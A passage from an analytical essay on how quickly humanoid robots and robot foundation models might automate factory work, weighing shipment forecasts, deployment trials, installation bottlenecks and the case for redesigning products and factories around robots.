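| Humanoids for manufacturing | 6,500 | 100% | 2037 |
| Humanoids for manufacturing | 6,500 | 300% | 2032 |
| Industrial robots of all types | 655,000 | 7% | 2040 |

The 300 percent row continues the recent growth rate, but it would require manufacturers to build about 27 million humanoids in 2032, more than 40 times the total number of industrial robots now built each year. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. Reaching that from Counterpoint's figure for 2026 would take growth of about 79 percent a year, which falls between the second and third rows.

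The last row matters because foundation models can control ordinary robot arms as well as humanoids, and have already done so in laboratories and at Siemens. The industry that makes these arms has about 12 times the output of the humanoid industry. However, many new arms replace old ones or do jobs such as welding that people gave up long ago. None of the rows includes the robots needed to replace those that wear out. If robots lasted five years, replacing them would delay the 25 percent case by about two years.

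### Robots built and robots at work

Most humanoids don't work in factories. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or data collection, and 19 percent for service and guiding visitors. Only 13 percent were for manufacturing and 5 percent for logistics.

Even a robot sold to a factory may only be used in a trial. Suppose half of the 6,500 manufacturing humanoids are working in regular production by the end of 2026, each covering two shifts at 85 percent of a worker's pace. They would do the work of about 5,500 people, or 3 to 4 percent of the peak workforce at Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant. This estimate leaves out the engineers who support them.

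AgiBot's numbers show a similar gap. It told Zhang in June that manufacturers were moving from pilots to bulk orders, and that it expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots for chip production, car parts, logistics and commercial services by the end of the year. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year. The 1,000 may include only bulk orders, but the difference suggests that useful work accounts for a small part of AgiBot's sales.

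Forecasts of how many humanoid robots would be installed have so far been more accurate than forecasts of where they would be used. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research expected total installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, which looks achievable. It also expected logistics, manufacturing and car making to account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. But manufacturing and logistics made up 18 percent in the first half of 2026, and DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public places drove growth in the third quarter.

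A better measure of automation would be the hours robots spend on paid production, adjusted for their speed, minus the hours people spend helping them. Suppliers rarely publish any of these figures.

### Reasons to expect fast change

The models used in factory trials are often a generation or more behind. The Siemens engineers reported their results in May 2026, but they used π0.5, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2025. By then, the company had released π\*0.6, which learns from practice, and π0.7, which follows instructions better. It had also developed a form of memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. π0.5's lack of memory was one of the problems at Siemens, so a repeat of the trial might go considerably better.

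In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), Timothy B. Lee argues that robotics had its equivalent of GPT-3 in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to produce robot actions. Capable software agents such as Claude Code came five years after GPT-3, and the same interval would bring robots to a similar stage in 2028. But a software agent can reach millions of users in a day, while a factory has to buy, install and approve each robot, so even if useful models arrive on Lee's schedule, widespread automation might come several years later.

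Trials are also getting cheaper. Adapting a model normally takes computing equipment, data-handling software, and people who understand both. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a hosted service that supplies all three. A factory uploads its demonstrations, Physical Intelligence fine-tunes the model on its own computers, and the robot sends camera images over the internet and receives movement commands back. A manufacturer with one robot could find out in a week or two whether a job is feasible, without hiring a machine learning team. Many more factories might then try jobs that no integrator would have considered.

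With a hosted model, a lost connection can stop the robot, and some customers won't allow images of unreleased products to leave the building. A manufacturer whose customer has approved a process would also need the old model version to stay available, although Physical Intelligence presents frequent updates as an advantage. The service is still in testing, and two weeks after it opened the company had no revenue but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Investors can therefore fund many cheap trials before factories start paying for them.

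Robot makers are expanding quickly too. TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* reports that UBTech's new plant in Liuzhou can build 10,000 humanoids a year. The company delivered only about 1,000 in the first half of 2026, so capacity isn't limiting its sales. Parts can still limit production. According to Zhang, AgiBot stationed a quality engineer at one supplier for more than three months, which helped raise the share of good parts from under 60 percent to over 95 percent. AgiBot told China Daily in July that it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026. That now looks very unlikely if it meant humanoids, because all makers together shipped about 38,000 in nine months.

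AI could speed up the research by writing code, building simulations and choosing experiments. The gain depends on how much of the research time goes to tests on real robots. If these tests take half of a project's time, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. Laboratories can run more robots in parallel, though, and better simulators would replace some of the tests.

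The most ambitious forecast comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper by the research organization Forethought. It argues that robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year once AI has automated intellectual work and robots have replaced human physical labor. A later Forethought series also estimates that an economy with free labor would double roughly every year. Humanoid output has grown faster than that in 2026, but from a tiny base, and people still do most of the work of building humanoids. The stock of industrial robots grew 9 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in eight years. These figures don't refute the forecast, because its conditions have not been met. A fall in the human hours needed to build each robot would be a better early sign than these growth rates.

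### Reasons to expect slow change

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap," based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist used half a million hours of data for GEN-1, which is about 57 years of continuous recording. An hour of movement and an hour of reading are hard to compare, and GEN-1 reached high success rates on some tasks anyway, so robots may not need to close the whole gap. Goldberg recommended using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, then collecting data as they work. AgiBot's stations at Longcheer, with their QR codes and force sensors, fit that advice.

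Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of the robot maker iRobot, raised a different objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He argued that robots can't learn dexterity from video of people working because the video doesn't record what their hands feel. Results since then are mixed. GEN-1 learned to pack phones after pretraining on data from wearable devices, which recorded more than ordinary video does. But in the BMW study, video pretraining gave almost no measurable advantage on the wire harness, the task in which touch probably matters most. Brooks also predicted that successful humanoids would have wheels instead of legs, as AgiBot's G2 does.

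Installation may become a bottleneck even if the models improve, because faster learning would shorten only part of the work. AgiBot's pace at Longcheer was four months for the first station and one to two weeks for each later one. At that pace, a team of engineers could set up the first station at a new site and 17 to 35 more in a year. Installing 100,000 stations a year would take roughly 3,000 to 6,000 such teams.

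If a factory's machines last ten years, it replaces about a tenth of them in a typical year, so learning robots will displace conventional automation slowly. That delay doesn't apply to manual jobs. A phone factory where most workers leave within a year could replace many of them with robots in a few months, without layoffs, by hiring fewer people. Low wages are a bigger obstacle to automating those jobs than the lifetime of existing equipment.

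UBS analyst Phyllis Wang told Zhang that humanoid sales are unlikely to surge from millions to tens of millions a year before 2030 because AI, training data and regulation are not ready. That is a safe prediction, given sales of about 50,000 in 2026. But factories could automate a great deal with far fewer robots, so we can infer little about them from it.

### Redesigning factories and products for robots

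All these estimates assume robots have to do the jobs people do now. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* argues that humanoids are useful mainly during a transition, because they fit into buildings with conveyors at hand height and aisles for walking. It compares them to the first electric motors in factories. Owners initially replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the old layout, so productivity rose only a little. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

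Manufacturers can also redesign products for easier assembly, as they already have with circuit boards and Nvidia's cable-free server trays. A tablet maker could keep the socket in the same place across models, leave a flat area for the gripper, and replace the ribbon cable with a rigid connector. Robots would then need much less flexibility than a person has. These changes could appear in the next model, about a year later, whereas rebuilding a factory takes longer and makes most sense when the owner needs a new one anyway.

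Redesigning a product around a fixed socket limits what designers can do with the battery and the case, and a contract manufacturer can't make its customers accept those limits. Standard parts also make conventional automation easier, and it may then be cheaper than a robot with a foundation model. The redesign could therefore bring automation forward while making a robot's ability to learn quickly less valuable.

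Fang, Tao and Li point out in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* that a factory with 70 percent of its tasks automated still needs parking, break rooms and comfortable temperatures for the people who do the rest. They estimate that an owner can leave these out only when robots can do 90 to 98 percent of the tasks, weighted by value. If every step counted equally, a phone factory would have to automate about 45 to 50 of its 50 to 55 manual steps to reach that point. Such a factory could then move somewhere dry and sunny with few workers nearby, but it could not easily return to human labor, as Tesla could when its robots slowed production in 2018.
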